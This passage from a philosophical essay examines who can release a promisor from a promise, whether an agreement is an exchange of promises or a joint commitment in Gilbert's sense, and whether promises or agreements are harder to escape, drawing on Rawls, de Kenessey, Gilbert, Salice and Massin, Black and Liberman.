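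Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace think that Principle F can't provide assurance on its own. Ben is supposed to feel sure of Ann because the principle obliges her to come, but it obliges her only if he already expects her. They therefore add a social practice of keeping promises, which gives Ben an initial reason to expect her. Principle F can then strengthen both his expectation and her duty. Van Roojen replies that all the conditions can be met at once, so none has to be met first. He thinks the real question is whether Ben's reason for believing Ann is the right kind of reason for a belief, and he argues that it can be. This dispute makes little difference to release, since Kolodny and Wallace's combined theory includes Principle F and can take the consent clause from it.

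### Release as a rule of the practice

Theories that rely wholly on a social practice have more trouble explaining why only the promisee can release the promisor. John Rawls compared promising to a game whose rules define the moves. Nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball, and in his view nobody can make a promise without the rules of promising. Those rules could include one that lets the promisee release the promisor. But a game's rules alone don't morally bind anyone, so Rawls adds a principle of fairness. Under this principle, people who voluntarily take the benefits of a just practice have to do their part in it, and someone who breaks a promise is free-riding.

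But Ann would then be free-riding on everyone who keeps promises, so, as van Roojen observes, they would all be equally entitled to complain, to expect an apology and to forgive her. Presumably Ben also couldn't release her on his own, just as one taxpayer can't excuse his neighbour's taxes. Ronquist points out that if Ann owes her promise to those who contribute to the practice, and Ben is a notorious promise-breaker, she might owe it to thousands of strangers but not to him. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy accepts part of this conclusion and denies that breaking a promise wrongs primarily the promisee.

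Ronquist tries to avoid it while keeping the practice. She argues that people contribute to promising by trusting promisors as well as by keeping promises. When her best friend promises to come to her birthday party, she feels assured because she knows her friend, not because strangers keep their promises. Her friend benefits from this trust and so owes the promise to her. The case of a stranger is less clear, since people may trust him only because most people keep their promises. Ronquist suggests that this general reliability is a background condition, like the roads that patients use to reach a hospital, and that it doesn't mean the promise is owed to everyone.

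This is a plausible account of whom Ann owes, but it doesn't yet explain why that person can release her. Ronquist takes it as uncontroversial that promisees can release promisors. She even uses this power in her argument, saying that Ben could cancel the promise at any time, so his not doing so suggests that he is willing to trust Ann. But a duty can be owed to someone who has no power to cancel it. Parents owe it to their baby to feed her, and she can't release them from that duty. An older child couldn't release them either, even by saying that she didn't mind going without dinner.

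Stephen Darwall also objects to practice theories because they misplace the wrong, but he puts more weight on standing. Other people can criticise Ann for breaking her promise, but Ben has a special standing to demand that she keep it. If that standing lets him choose not to demand the lift at all, it also gives him the power to release her. But we need an argument that promises give the promisee this choice, since the baby's case suggests that some directed duties don't give it to the person they are owed to.

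A practice theorist could instead defend the rule by its usefulness. Ronquist retells David Hume's example of two farmers, one whose crops are ripe today and one whose crops will be ripe tomorrow, who each need the other's help. Suppose that hail destroys the second farmer's crops overnight. The first farmer would waste a morning by turning up, and the second farmer is the one who knows this. A rule that lets the second farmer cancel saves that effort, whereas a rule that let the first farmer cancel after his own harvest was in would ruin the arrangement. This explains why the promisee and not the promisor can cancel, but only as a good rule that people happen to have. A village that let its priest release people from promises would have a different practice, which might also work.

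### Deciding together

De Kenessey argues that a promise is a proposal in joint deliberation, a view close to Gilbert's, and he derives the asymmetry from how people decide things jointly. Two people can jointly decide what only one of them will do, as when campers settle that one of them will build the fire. People can decide jointly in two ways. In *propose-and-ratify*, a proposal fails unless the others explicitly accept it. In *propose-and-challenge*, it succeeds unless somebody raises an objection that stands up. When Ann offers Ben a lift, she uses the first method, so she needn't come if he says nothing. When she promises him one, she uses the second, so she must come even if he says nothing.

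De Kenessey sees that this creates a problem about release. Anyone who takes part in a joint decision can propose to undo it, so Ann and Ben ought to be equally able to cancel the drive. He answers that people evaluate the two proposals by different methods. The burden of the drive falls mainly on Ann, who will be too eager to get out of it, so her proposal to cancel needs Ben's explicit agreement. Ben benefits from the drive and will tend to be too reluctant to give it up, so his proposal succeeds unless Ann successfully challenges it. De Kenessey thinks a sensible practice of deciding together would correct for both biases in this way.

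De Kenessey's theory has the most explicit mechanism of these, but it ties release to who usually bears the burden of a promise. Suppose Ann promises to come to Ben's party, which she is looking forward to, and Ben begins to regret inviting her. Now he is the one who is too eager to cancel. If the methods existed to correct for bias, they should be reversed, so that Ben would need Ann's explicit agreement and she could drop out unless he objected. But she still can't retract her promise, and he can still release her, though that would be rude. De Kenessey could say that one rule for all promises is simpler than working out who is biased each time. That is reasonable, but it makes the asymmetry a convenient generalisation, much as it is for the defender of Hume's farmers.

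### Hard cases for release

**A release under threat.** Suppose Ann threatens to reveal something embarrassing about Ben unless he releases her from her promise, and he does. She is surely still bound. De Kenessey's treatment of Bert and his gun extends to this case. He holds that people make a joint decision only if they deliberate in good faith, and that if Bert did so, he would have to admit that being shot should never have been among Anna's options. Ann would have to admit the same about Ben being exposed, so she and Ben haven't jointly cancelled her promise. The same reasoning applies to deception. In another case from Thomson, Cora promises Diego a thousand dollars for a Van Gogh that he knows is a forgery, and her promise doesn't bind her. Similarly, Ben's release wouldn't free Ann if she had obtained it by lying to him about her car breaking down.

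But the test of good faith may be too strict for releases. De Kenessey suggests that someone who knows a joint decision is unjustified and deliberately doesn't challenge it is probably acting in bad faith. Suppose Ben badly needs the lift but too generously lets Ann off because she sounds tired. She knows he shouldn't have, and keeps quiet. She may be selfish, but he has released her. The authority theories explain this more easily, because someone with authority can use it unwisely. They need only the further condition that a release obtained by coercion or deception doesn't count, as people already accept for consent.

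**An unreachable promisee.** On Thursday night Ann hears that the airline has cancelled Ben's flight, and she can't reach him. Van Roojen suggests in a footnote that Principle F might need a further clause for cases where the promisor knows the promisee would release her. Adding one makes sense if the consent clause is there to protect Ben's interests. It fits badly with the authority theories, since someone who would have lent his car if asked still hasn't lent it. Defenders of those theories can still say that the promise had an unspoken condition, that there be a flight to catch.

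Conditions help less in the case of the dying companion on the desert island. Suppose the survivor promised to give the dead man's savings to his brother, who turns out to be a millionaire. The survivor may feel sure that his friend would have changed his mind. Van Roojen's extra clause could free him if he really knew this, but without it he remains bound. The danger of the clause is that it makes the promisor the judge of her own release, and she will often find it easy to believe that the promisee wouldn't have minded.

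If Ann promises a lift to both Ben and his colleague Carla, and Ben decides to take the train, it seems clear that Ann still has to drive Carla. Reinach's correlation between claims and obligations gives this result if Ben and Carla each have a claim, since Ben can waive only his own. If Ann promised them a single thing together, such as hosting their joint leaving party, Ben can give up his own claim to the party but can't cancel Carla's. De Kenessey's theory would give Carla a chance to object to calling the party off. The case is awkward for an unmodified practice theory, because if Ann owed every promise to everyone who keeps promises, each promise would have millions of promisees, and no single one of them could release her.

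**A promise for somebody else's benefit.** Ann might promise Ben that she will drive his young daughter to the airport. Hart discussed a case of this kind, in which one friend promises another to look after his aged mother while he is away. He thought that the son, and not his mother, had the right to her care and could release the friend from providing it. The mother would benefit, but the friend hadn't promised *her* anything. So the power to release doesn't simply follow the benefit. Ben might wrong his daughter by releasing Ann without finding another driver, and if Ann has also told the girl that she can count on her, Ann may owe her something separately. (Some legal systems give third parties rights of their own.)

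Sometimes the promisor also acts for the promisee. Suppose Ann manages the affairs of an elderly aunt who can no longer make decisions, promises her a weekly visit, and accepts the promise on her behalf. As her aunt's proxy, Ann could apparently release herself. Self-release makes a promise to oneself flimsy, but here the claim is still her aunt's, and Ann may use the power only for her aunt's good. If she cancels the visits because she would rather watch television, she has abused her position and arguably hasn't released herself.

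**A promisor who wants to stay bound.** Salice and Massin describe Laura, who keeps missing her runs. To motivate herself, she promises her flatmate Sam that she will go for a run at five. Sam keeps doing the dishes and says nothing. They argue that Laura is bound even though Sam hasn't accepted her promise, and that he can hold her to it. He might do so if, for example, he had arranged an online meeting for five and needed her room.

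Suppose that Sam tells her at four not to bother on his account, and Laura protests that she wanted the pressure. On de Kenessey's theory, her protest seems to count as a challenge, which might leave her bound if her reasons were good enough. For Hart and Owens, her protest changes nothing, because the decision is Sam's. Hart and Owens have the stronger position. Shiffrin points out that people have an interest in keeping out of the sometimes awkward relations that promises create, and that a right to reject a promise or waive performance is enough to protect that interest. If Laura could refuse to be released, Sam would have to remain her promisee against his will.

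Laura could try to prevent this by getting Sam to promise that he won't release her. If he lets her off anyway, he has broken his promise, but it is unclear whether she still has to run. His promise may only have made it wrong for him to use his power to release her, in which case she is free and has a complaint against him. If it took that power away, neither of them can end her obligation alone, because she has to release him from his promise before he can release her from hers.

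## Whether an agreement is an exchange of promises

Laura promised Sam that she would run, and Sam then promised not to release her. If his promise took away his power to release her, the two promises together created a duty that neither can end alone. Gilbert describes agreements in much the same way, so perhaps an agreement is just a pair of promises, one from each party.

The orthodox view among philosophers is that an agreement is an exchange of promises. On this view, when Ann and Ben agree that she will drive and he will pay for the parking, she promises to drive and he promises to pay, whether or not either of them uses the word "promise". One advantage of the view is that whatever explains why promises bind will also explain why agreements do. It also resembles the way common-law writers describe some contracts, though Gilbert notes that this doesn't settle what people ordinarily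 mean by an agreement. If the view is correct, agreements can bind more or less firmly than promises only because of how people combine the promises in them.

Klass's friend Christian could sensibly ask for a promise when he already had an agreement, which is one reason to doubt that an agreement is an exchange of promises. An orthodox philosopher can answer by using "promise" more widely, as Shiffrin and Scanlon do. Gilbert's objection is harder to avoid because it concerns the structure of the duties and also applies to promises in the wide sense.

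### Why two promises may not make an agreement

Suppose that when Mike proposes to walk Fido at three, he is in effect promising to do it, and that when Jane says "That's fine", she is promising to feed Fido at five. The first of Gilbert's two objections to this description is that Mike's duty would begin as soon as he spoke. If the phone rang before Jane could answer, he would already have to walk the dog while she owed nothing, whereas the duties of people who make an agreement seem to begin together. This objection isn't decisive. If a promise doesn't bind until the promisee accepts it, Jane's reply could both accept Mike's promise and make her own, which Mike has accepted in advance by proposing the plan.

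The other, more serious fault is that once Mike and Jane have both promised, each duty exists independently of the other, so Mike's failure to walk Fido leaves Jane's duty to feed him unchanged. Gilbert considers whether a definition could remove the problem, and coins the word "shmagreement" for an exchange of promises that counts as broken when either party breaks a promise. If Mike doesn't walk Fido at three, the shmagreement is broken, but Jane hasn't broken her own promise and still has to keep it. It wouldn't help to stipulate that Mike's breach also breaks Jane's promise, because something Mike could break for her wouldn't be a promise. Only Jane can break her promise, by not feeding Fido at five.

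Adding a condition seems the obvious repair, and it could go in either of two places. Suppose Mike says that, on condition that Jane promises to feed Fido, he promises to walk him. When Jane promises, she satisfies his condition, so both duties can begin at the same time. This solves the timing problem, but both duties are now unconditional, so Jane must still feed Fido if Mike fails to walk him.

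Alternatively, the condition could be part of what each of them promises. Mike promises to walk Fido if Jane feeds him, and Jane promises to feed Fido if Mike walks him. Jane then doesn't have to feed Fido if Mike fails to walk him. But Gilbert objects that these promises alone give neither of them a reason to act. Each will have one only after finding grounds to think the other will act, and the promises don't provide those grounds. People who have made an agreement, however, have a reason to act straight away.

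It also follows that Mike and Jane could both do nothing without breaking a promise. Mike has promised to walk Fido if Jane feeds him, and Jane has promised to feed Fido if Mike walks him. If neither of them acts, neither condition is met, so neither promise is broken. Yet nobody would say that Mike and Jane had kept their agreement.

Gilbert concludes that a typical everyday agreement creates duties that begin at the same time, are unconditional, and can't exist without each other. She also concludes that no exchange of promises creates duties with all three features. She leaves open whether two people who say "I promise" to each other, and mean it literally, may call the result an agreement.

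### An agreement as a joint decision

On Gilbert's own account, an agreement is a joint decision. When Ann decides to drive, she comes to accept that she is to drive. When two people agree, they come to accept *jointly* that one or both of them are to do certain things. Gilbert guesses that whether people say "we decided" or "we agreed" depends on where they started. Members of a committee already form a group, so they say "we decided". Two people with separate aims say "we agreed", although they end up in the same position. In her example of the second kind, she emails someone she knows only by name, offering to answer all of that person's messages if that person will answer all of hers, and a reply of "Yes" is enough to make the agreement.

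Mike and Jane's agreement comes about in three steps:

1. Mike expresses to Jane his willingness to accept, jointly with her, a plan on which he walks Fido at three and she feeds him at five.
2. Jane expresses the same willingness to Mike.
3. Both expressions are common knowledge between them, which means roughly that they are out in the open.

Only at that point do Mike and Jane have a joint commitment. Neither is committed before the other, because Mike's proposal doesn't commit him to anything until Jane answers. Someone who asks "Shall we dance?" is in the same position. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) adds that the two expressions need not be conditional in form, although some of her readers had thought they must be. Each party understands that the commitment requires both of them.

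The list leaves out several things that other philosophers have thought essential. Mike and Jane don't need a social practice of making agreements, and neither has to rely on the other. Gilbert suggests testing this with a pointless agreement that a friend will say "Bip" and you will say "Bop" once she has left the room. Neither of you cares whether it happens or plans anything around it, but the agreement still seems to bind you. If Gilbert is right, Klass's suggestion that the duties of agreement come from reliance can't be the whole explanation. But the example is so trivial that it is easy to doubt that someone who forgets to say "Bop" has done anything wrong.

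Some philosophers have worried that a joint commitment needs a group mind to have it. Gilbert adds to the worry by calling people who are jointly committed a "plural subject", but she denies that joint commitment creates a new centre of consciousness. The commitment belongs to Mike and Jane together, and each of them has an individual commitment only because of the joint one.

Mike therefore has to walk Fido, and Jane has to feed him. They also have to avoid getting in each other's way, so Jane shouldn't take Fido to her sister's house at half past two. Each has the standing to demand that the other do their part, and to rebuke the other for failing. Gilbert distinguishes having this standing from being justified in using it. Jane could have the standing to demand that Mike walk Fido and still be unkind to insist on it when he has a fever.

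In *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, Andersen and Andersen retell a story that Gilbert often uses to illustrate this standing. Queenie and Rom are walking to a neighbouring town. Halfway there Queenie falls behind, Rom tells her to hurry up, and she apologises. Later she stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is taken aback and thinks she can't just decide that. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. Gilbert infers that Queenie owed it to Rom to keep walking, though rudeness on her part could also explain his reaction.

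### Ending a joint commitment

Mike can undo a personal decision by changing his mind, because it came from his will alone. His agreement with Jane came from both their wills, and Gilbert concludes that it takes both of them to rescind it. Gilbert compares a joint commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither could do alone.

The comparison is better at illustrating how a joint commitment begins than how it ends, since either person can make the string go slack by letting go. More generally, something that takes two people to create, such as a friendship, need not take two to end. Gilbert therefore needs her further claim that the commitment belongs to a single subject, "we", so that only *we* can change our mind about it. A philosopher who thinks that Mike and Jane merely have two intentions that fit together will not accept this claim. According to Andersen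 and Andersen, many philosophers who write about shared intention find the ban on withdrawing alone too strong.

Gilbert treats the ban on withdrawing without the other person's permission as a default that people can alter. In another version of the shopping trip, Queenie isn't sure she wants to walk the whole way, so before they set out she gets Rom to agree that she may stop whenever she likes. She can then stop without his permission. Gilbert says that a background understanding of this kind in effect allows one person to rescind the commitment.

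What happens when one party breaks an agreement is less settled. In 1993 Gilbert held that when one party breaks a joint commitment, it is broken for all of them and no longer binds anyone. On her view, that is why Jane doesn't have to feed Fido after Mike defaults. But suppose two housemates agree to cook on alternate nights for a year, and one of them forgets a Tuesday in March. Gilbert's view implies that he no longer has to cook at all. If every breach ended the agreement, anyone could get out of one by breaking it once.

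Gilbert later changed her position. Andersen and Andersen report that she came to think a breach generally makes the commitment *voidable*, meaning that the remaining parties may end it but don't have to. On this view, the housemate who kept to the rota can choose whether to continue. Gilbert made an exception for cases where two people each have effectively only one thing to do. In her example, X is to go to the beach with Y today, and Y is to go to the movies with X tomorrow. If X doesn't go to the beach, Y is no longer bound by a commitment that she can't remove on her own. Mike and Jane's agreement falls under this exception, so Gilbert can keep her verdict about Fido. But in longer agreements, her revised view leaves the innocent party with a duty until that party decides to end it, much like the dangling duty that Gilbert objected to in exchanges of promises.

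Andersen and Andersen imagine that Alex, Brian and Corinne agree one morning to make lasagne at Brian's house that night, and then a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. They propose that the storm leaves the agreement in place but morally obliges Brian to waive his right to rebuke his guests. The guests stay at home, which violates the agreement, and their violation ends it. Andersen and Andersen reject the natural explanation, that the storm ended the agreement because the three had an unspoken condition about danger. On that explanation, whether Corinne violated the agreement by staying at home would depend on where Alex lived. If Alex lived in Brian's building, those two could still cook together, so the storm wouldn't have ended the agreement and Corinne would violate it.

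It seems harsh to say that someone who stays off the roads in a violent storm has violated an agreement. The unspoken condition could instead be that each guest will come unless travelling is dangerous for *that guest*. Corinne is then excused no matter where Alex lives, and he and Brian can still make the lasagne.

### Agreements at gunpoint

None of Gilbert's three steps requires that the parties be free to refuse, so she accepts that people can make genuine agreements under threat, and that these agreements create obligations too. If a man agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him, he really has agreed. Gilbert finds support for this in how people talk. Someone who asks "Why on earth did you agree?" and hears "He forced me to" doesn't normally conclude that there was no agreement.

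De Kenessey held that the threatened woman whom Bert sends to her bank owes him nothing. Gilbert can agree in one sense. The agreement can be in force without settling what she ought to do, as with the party missed to save a life. Its obligation may not be a moral one, though it matters morally. Similarly, the fact that a certain cheese would blind your guests isn't a moral fact, but it affects whether you ought to serve it. So the man may be right that he owes Emily's father nothing, if by "owe" he means what morality requires of him.

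This makes the theory consistent, but it means the obligation can't be what makes breaking a free agreement wrong, since a coerced agreement creates the same obligation. Gilbert would need to add that a joint commitment gives people a moral reason to comply when they entered it fairly. Orthodox philosophers would say that they have been talking about this moral reason all along.

### Replies from the defenders of promises

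The philosopher Kent Bach objected in 1995 that Gilbert's examples are exchanges of promises only in a weak sense. He set out to defend the orthodox view by asking what it is to exchange promises in a fuller sense. People exchange objects in both senses. Two friends who give each other books at Christmas have exchanged presents, but each book is a gift, and neither friend can demand the return of the book she gave if the other is lost in the post. Two collectors who swap stamps each give one stamp in return for the other. If people can trade promises in this way, the promises in an agreement might depend on each other after all.

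Much depends on what each party is trading for. If Jane gives her promise in return for Mike's *promise*, she gets what she wanted as soon as he makes it, and it isn't obvious why his later failure to keep it should free her. If she gives it in return for the *walk*, her promise depends on his performance, and the problem of who has to act comes back.

One kind of exchange avoids both difficulties. Mike promises outright to walk Fido at three, and Jane promises to feed him at five unless Mike has failed to walk him. Mike then has a reason to act immediately, Jane is free if he defaults, and if neither does anything, Mike has broken his promise. Similarly, Ben could promise outright to pay by Thursday, and Ann could promise to drive on Friday unless he hasn't paid. In many agreements, one party is due to act first, as in these cases. When both must act at the same moment, it is harder to say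 whose promise should be unconditional.

Gilbert could object that the duties are not interdependent in her sense, since Mike's could exist without Jane's. If Jane announces at two o'clock that she is going out and won't be feeding anybody, Mike must still walk Fido, because he promised to do so whatever she does. He could add an exception for that, and another for the next difficulty. But people make agreements in a few words, so it is hard to believe that "That's fine" contains so many clauses. One reply is that people leave most of the conditions on their promises unspoken. When Ann promises Ben a lift, she doesn't mention what happens if the airport closes.

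In articles in *Legal Theory* in 2004 and 2007, Oliver Black uses a simpler model in which one party makes a conditional undertaking and the other meets it with an unconditional one. For example, Mike undertakes to walk Fido if Jane undertakes to feed him, and Jane then undertakes to feed him. In the later article, Black argues that two people have an agreement when one makes an offer and the other accepts it. This theory fits the conversation well, because Mike's question sounds like an offer and Jane can accept it without making a long statement of her own. Both duties also begin when she accepts.

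Black's model resembles the exchange that Gilbert had rejected on the ground that its condition stops mattering once both parties have spoken. He disputes her criteria for an agreement, and the housemates' case gives some reason to think that interdependence is too strict a requirement. The housemates plainly still have an agreement after the missed Tuesday, and Gilbert's later view allows for this. If agreements don't always collapse when one party defaults, a theory of agreement has to explain when a default frees the other party. For an offer and acceptance, that could depend on the terms of the offer and on what the two people would obviously have said about default if asked.

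*Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) also holds that agreements consist of promises, but it places their interdependence in what causes and motivates people to make them. Each party believes that she will promise to do her part if and only if the other promises to do his. This belief moves her to promise, and both parties are aware of this. The account explains why Ann would say that she agreed to drive because Ben agreed to pay. It is less helpful in explaining what happens if one of them doesn't do their part. Two friends might each buy a house in the same street only because the other is doing so, but if one sale falls through, the other friend still owns her house. Similarly, Ann may promise only because Ben does and still have to drive when he doesn't pay.

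These replies show that Gilbert was too quick to rule out every exchange of promises. She is right that two unconditional promises are not an agreement, but promises with the right conditions can imitate much of what she wants from one, particularly when one party acts first. Release is harder to imitate, because Ann could release Ben from his promise but can't cancel half of a joint commitment. If Ann tells Ben to forget about paying for the parking, Gilbert could say that Ann is proposing a new agreement, in which she drives for nothing, and that Ben will be happy to accept. Still, it seems strange that Ben should have to accept before he stops owing the money.

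### A promise as a joint commitment

In "Three Dogmas about Promising" (2011), Gilbert explained promises as joint commitments, rather than explaining agreements as exchanges of promises, as the orthodox view does. The dogmas in her title are that promises bind because of moral principles, that nobody can create an obligation merely by willing it, and that a promise to do something immoral creates no obligation. She set two intuitions against them: that a promise always obligates the promisor, and that the promisor owes the promised act to the promisee.

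Salice and Massin, who share both intuitions, set out the resulting theory before criticising it. On this theory, Ann promises Ben a lift when they openly and explicitly commit themselves, together, to a plan for Ann to drive him. The plan gives only Ann something to do, whereas an agreement to share the work would give each of them a task.

This view would explain some facts about promises. Ann can't retract because she didn't create the commitment alone. She owes the drive to Ben in particular because he is the other party. Even Hume's puzzle about willing an obligation looks less worrying, since the obligation comes from two wills and not just from Ann's.

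Gilbert also thinks that promisees have duties. If Ann promises to phone Ben and he says yes but then takes his phone off the hook, she can complain. Salice and Massin trace this to a general moral duty not to frustrate other people's intentions, which a bystander would also have. But people who accept a lift should also be at the door when the car arrives, or tell the driver that they have left, and a bystander who overheard the promise has no such duty. Gilbert's theory plausibly explains the difference.

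Salice and Massin raise several objections to Gilbert's theory, most of them based on Reinach. One concerns who makes a promise. Suppose a demon will kill the first person to make a promise, and Sam shouts that he promises never to forget Laura. It would be surprising if the demon had to kill Laura too, but on Gilbert's theory she and Sam made the promise together. Gilbert could answer that there is no promise yet because Laura hasn't accepted it. This works only if every promise needs acceptance, which Salice and Massin deny. Even if Laura says "Thank you", and so helps to complete the promise on Gilbert's view, it still seems wrong to say that she made one.

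They raise a similar problem about blame. If Sam promises Laura that he will kill a cat for fun, Laura isn't responsible for his cruelty. Acceptance does seem to matter, because Laura is innocent if she said nothing but deserves some of the blame if she told him it was a wonderful idea. Even then, she isn't as much to blame as Sam, and Gilbert can point out that the plan was for Sam to kill the cat.

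Another objection is that Ann promised to drive, not to endorse a plan of driving. If she and Ben are committed to endorsing the plan, perhaps she could satisfy the commitment by sincerely endorsing it without driving. Gilbert has a good reply, which Salice and Massin consider: Ann and Ben have already made the decision, and it now requires Ann to drive. Salice and Massin answer that their objection depends on two assumptions about how commitments produce duties, and fails if those assumptions are mistaken. They also doubt that anyone can be committed to another person's action. But de Kenessey's campers can easily decide together that one of them will build the fire.

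Release is the more serious difficulty. If a promise is a joint commitment, both parties must agree to end it, so Ben shouldn't be able to release the promisor on his own. Gilbert gave two answers to this objection.

Gilbert's first answer was to doubt that promisees always have the power of release. She thought philosophers concentrate on promises that the promisee has asked for and the promisor would rather not keep, so the promisor is unlikely to object to being released. Suppose instead that Joe promises to return a friend's book on Tuesday. The friend phones to say that Joe can keep it, and Joe replies that he promised to return it and is going to. Gilbert found it at best unclear whether the friend could insist that the promise was over.

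Salice and Massin think the friend could. She has cancelled Joe's duty to return the book but hasn't forbidden him to return it, so he can still do what he says he'll do. If his protest seems to have some force, that may be because when he said "I promise", he also asked her to accept the book on Tuesday. By saying yes, she might have taken on a duty of her own, which she can't cancel. Their reply looks right when we consider what would happen if Joe insisted on returning the book and then forgot. His friend might tease him, but she could hardly accuse him of breaking the original promise after she had told him to keep the book.

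Gilbert's second answer was to add the power of release to the theory. She suggested that a promise is a joint decision that comes with an understanding that it "stands at the pleasure of" the promisee. This is Queenie's arrangement with Rom in another form. Other joint commitments also put one person in charge. If a wife tells her husband to decide where they will go and he says okay, Gilbert allows that he can then commit them both by himself. If so, two people can presumably also agree to give one of them the power to end a joint commitment.

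Salice and Massin object that many people make promises without having any such understanding. Sam can release Laura even if he has never considered whether he can. Gilbert could reply that people can have an understanding without having thought about it. Most English speakers have never considered where to put adjectives, but they notice when somebody gets it wrong. Laura would be just as puzzled if Sam told her that he would love to let her off but lacked the power.

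Even so, the second answer doesn't explain why people attach this understanding to promises and not to agreements. To explain that, Gilbert would need to borrow from the accounts that appeal to the promisee's authority or to the usefulness of the practice. If promises and agreements are both joint commitments, and the power of release comes from an understanding between the parties, then they differ in who can end them only because their terms differ. Ann and Ben could make an agreement that Ben alone may cancel, or a promise that he can cancel only with Ann's consent.

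## Whether promises or agreements are harder to escape

Ann and Ben can vary the terms of either kind of commitment, so calling it a promise or an agreement doesn't determine who can get out of it. The table compares four structures instead. In each, Ann is to drive Ben to the airport on Friday, and in all but the one-way promise, Ben is to pay for the parking by Thursday.

| Structure | Who can end it | Whether Ben's failure to pay frees Ann | What remains if Ben lets Ann off |
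|---|---|---|---|
| One-way promise: Ann promises to drive | Ben alone | The question doesn't arise, because Ben owes nothing | Nothing |
| Two independent promises: Ann promises to drive, and Ben promises to pay | Ben can cancel Ann's duty, and Ann can cancel Ben's | No | Ben still has to pay until Ann releases him |
| Two promises conditional on each other: Ann promises to drive if Ben pays, and Ben promises to pay if Ann drives | Ben can cancel Ann's promise, and Ann can cancel Ben's | Yes, because her condition isn't met | Ben's promise to pay if Ann drives, which asks nothing of him if she stays at home |
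| Joint decision: they decide together that she will drive and he will pay | Ann and Ben together | Yes, in a case as simple as this | Everything, until Ann accepts; they then have a new agreement or none |

The joint decision row shows agreements as Gilbert understands them. Philosophers who think agreements consist of promises would place them in the rows above it.

Two promises conditional on each other are the easiest of the four to escape, because Ann and Ben can both do nothing without breaking a promise or asking to be released. Gilbert points out that a promisor can never break a promise once its condition has failed, because the time to keep it will not come.

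### The argument that promises are firmer

Someone who thinks promises are firmer can point out that a promisor plays no part in her own release, whereas a party to an agreement takes part in rescinding it. An agreement may also lapse because the other side has failed to do something, but a promise doesn't.

At least when the parties haven't arranged otherwise, a promisee can release a promisor alone, while ending an agreement takes both parties' consent. This difference doesn't make either one harder to escape. Suppose Ann wakes up on Friday and wants to stay in bed instead of giving Ben a lift. If she promised him the lift, she needs his consent. If they have an agreement, she needs his consent and her own, but she already has her own, so in both cases she needs only Ben's. Her say in ending the agreement makes a difference only when Ben wants to end it and she doesn't, because she can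 then keep it going.

Ben may be more willing to consent in one case than in the other, though. Suppose a train to the airport costs £10, parking costs £15, and Ben doesn't mind how he travels. If Ann promised him a free lift, releasing her will cost him £10, so he has a reason to refuse. If they agreed that she would drive and he would pay for parking, dropping the agreement means he pays £10 for the train instead of £15 for parking, so he has a reason to consent. The promise is harder for Ann to escape here, but only because Ben gains nothing by releasing her from it. If the only alternative were a £60 taxi, he would have reason to refuse in both cases.

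The other fact, that a promise survives the other side's failure, applies only when both sides have made promises. If someone makes a one-way promise to Ben, Ben has no part that he could fail to do. The relevant comparison is therefore between a joint decision and two independent promises, each of which binds even if the other is broken. It is unclear how often people make such promises.

*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* gives a reason for doubt. Liberman argues there that many promises have implicit conditions, which come from what people generally assume about such arrangements. If you promise to come to a party but your car breaks down and a taxi would cost $50, it is usually acceptable to stay at home. It is not acceptable to stay away because someone offers you $50 to work that evening, although the money is the same. People who promise to be somewhere assume that they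 will be able to travel in the normal way, but not that they are free to accept a better offer. If Ann and Ben both understood that she was driving because he was paying, his payment could be an implicit condition of this kind.

Liberman's treatment of false beliefs seems to point the other way. In one case, Irene promises to buy Harry a cinema ticket because they both think the cinema takes only cash and he has none. When she learns that it takes cards, she no longer has to buy the ticket. But Liberman says that a false belief frees the promisor only if correcting it removes a reason that the *promisee* needed for accepting. Ann falsely believed that Ben would pay, but Ben accepted because he had a flight to catch. He still has one, so by this test Ann has to drive.

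The test is incomplete, however, because it gives the wrong result in another of Liberman's cases. Harry knows that the cinema takes cards but lies about it to get a free ticket. Liberman says, plausibly, that Irene is free of her promise once she discovers the lie. Yet Harry still has all his original reasons for accepting the promise, so something about how he behaved must free her. If a promisee's lie can free a promisor, his failure to pay for what he is getting might do so too.

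Some agreements, such as the housemates' cooking rota, don't lapse when somebody defaults. Ben's default also doesn't release Ann if she caused it, for instance by giving him the wrong payment details for the car park. Liberman makes a similar point about promises. In his example, Diego promises his mother doughnuts from her favourite shop and then burns the shop down overnight. He can't excuse himself by saying that the doughnuts are no longer available.

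Hobbes saw another weakness in exchanges of trust. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a covenant neither side performs at once becomes void on any reasonable suspicion if no power exists to enforce it. The suspicion must come from something new, since whatever didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't excuse him from performing. So if Ben hears on Wednesday that Ann has sold her car, he might be free to keep his money, but he couldn't excuse himself by citing unreliability he already knew about. If Ann makes a one-way promise, she has no such excuse, because she isn't relying on Ben for anything.

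This part of the argument therefore holds for some pairs of commitments. If Ann and Ben clearly meant their promises to be independent, Ann's promise will still bind her after a default by Ben that would end a simple agreement. This matters only if Ben is likely to default.

### The argument that agreements are firmer

The rival argument is that agreements are harder to escape, because Ben can release Ann from her promise by himself with a text message, but no single person can end an agreement. The parties to an agreement also hold claims against each other, while a one-way promise gives a claim only to the promisee.

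Some would dispute the claim that no single person can end an agreement. If agreements consist of promises, Ann and Ben can each cancel the other's duty at any time. But neither can cancel their own duty, whichever of the rival theories is right.

That is also true of a promise. When Ben sends his text, he ends Ann's duty. He doesn't escape one himself, because he was already free to take the train. If he has agreed to pay for the parking, he needs Ann's consent to get out of it. So the agreement binds Ben more firmly, because the promise didn't bind him at all. For Ann, the two are equally hard to leave as far as the powers of release go. The puzzle about exit arose from comparing how easily *somebody* could end each commitment, when the person who can end a promise isn't the one who has to keep it.

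The argument also assumes that a commitment is harder to end if more people have to consent. This is partly right, because if Ann needs Carla's consent as well as Ben's, her chances can't be better than if she needed only Ben's. They are the same only if Carla is certain to say yes whenever Ben does. But replacing a promise with an agreement can also change what people want, as it did when Ben could save £15 by dropping the agreement, and it can change whose consent is needed. In terms of Gilbert's comparison with locks, one key may be harder to get than five if its owner wants the door to stay shut and the owners of the five all want to open it.

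Ann's claim to the parking money doesn't strengthen Ben's claim to the lift, because the two claims concern different acts. A larger agreement can give several people a claim to the same act. If Ann, Ben and Carla agree to share the driving on a long trip, both Ben and Carla can object when Ann drops out. But Ann could have given them the same two claims by promising each of them to do her share. People who are party to an agreement may also be in a weak position to insist on it. If Carla has missed her own turn to drive, Ann will probably not take her complaint very seriously.

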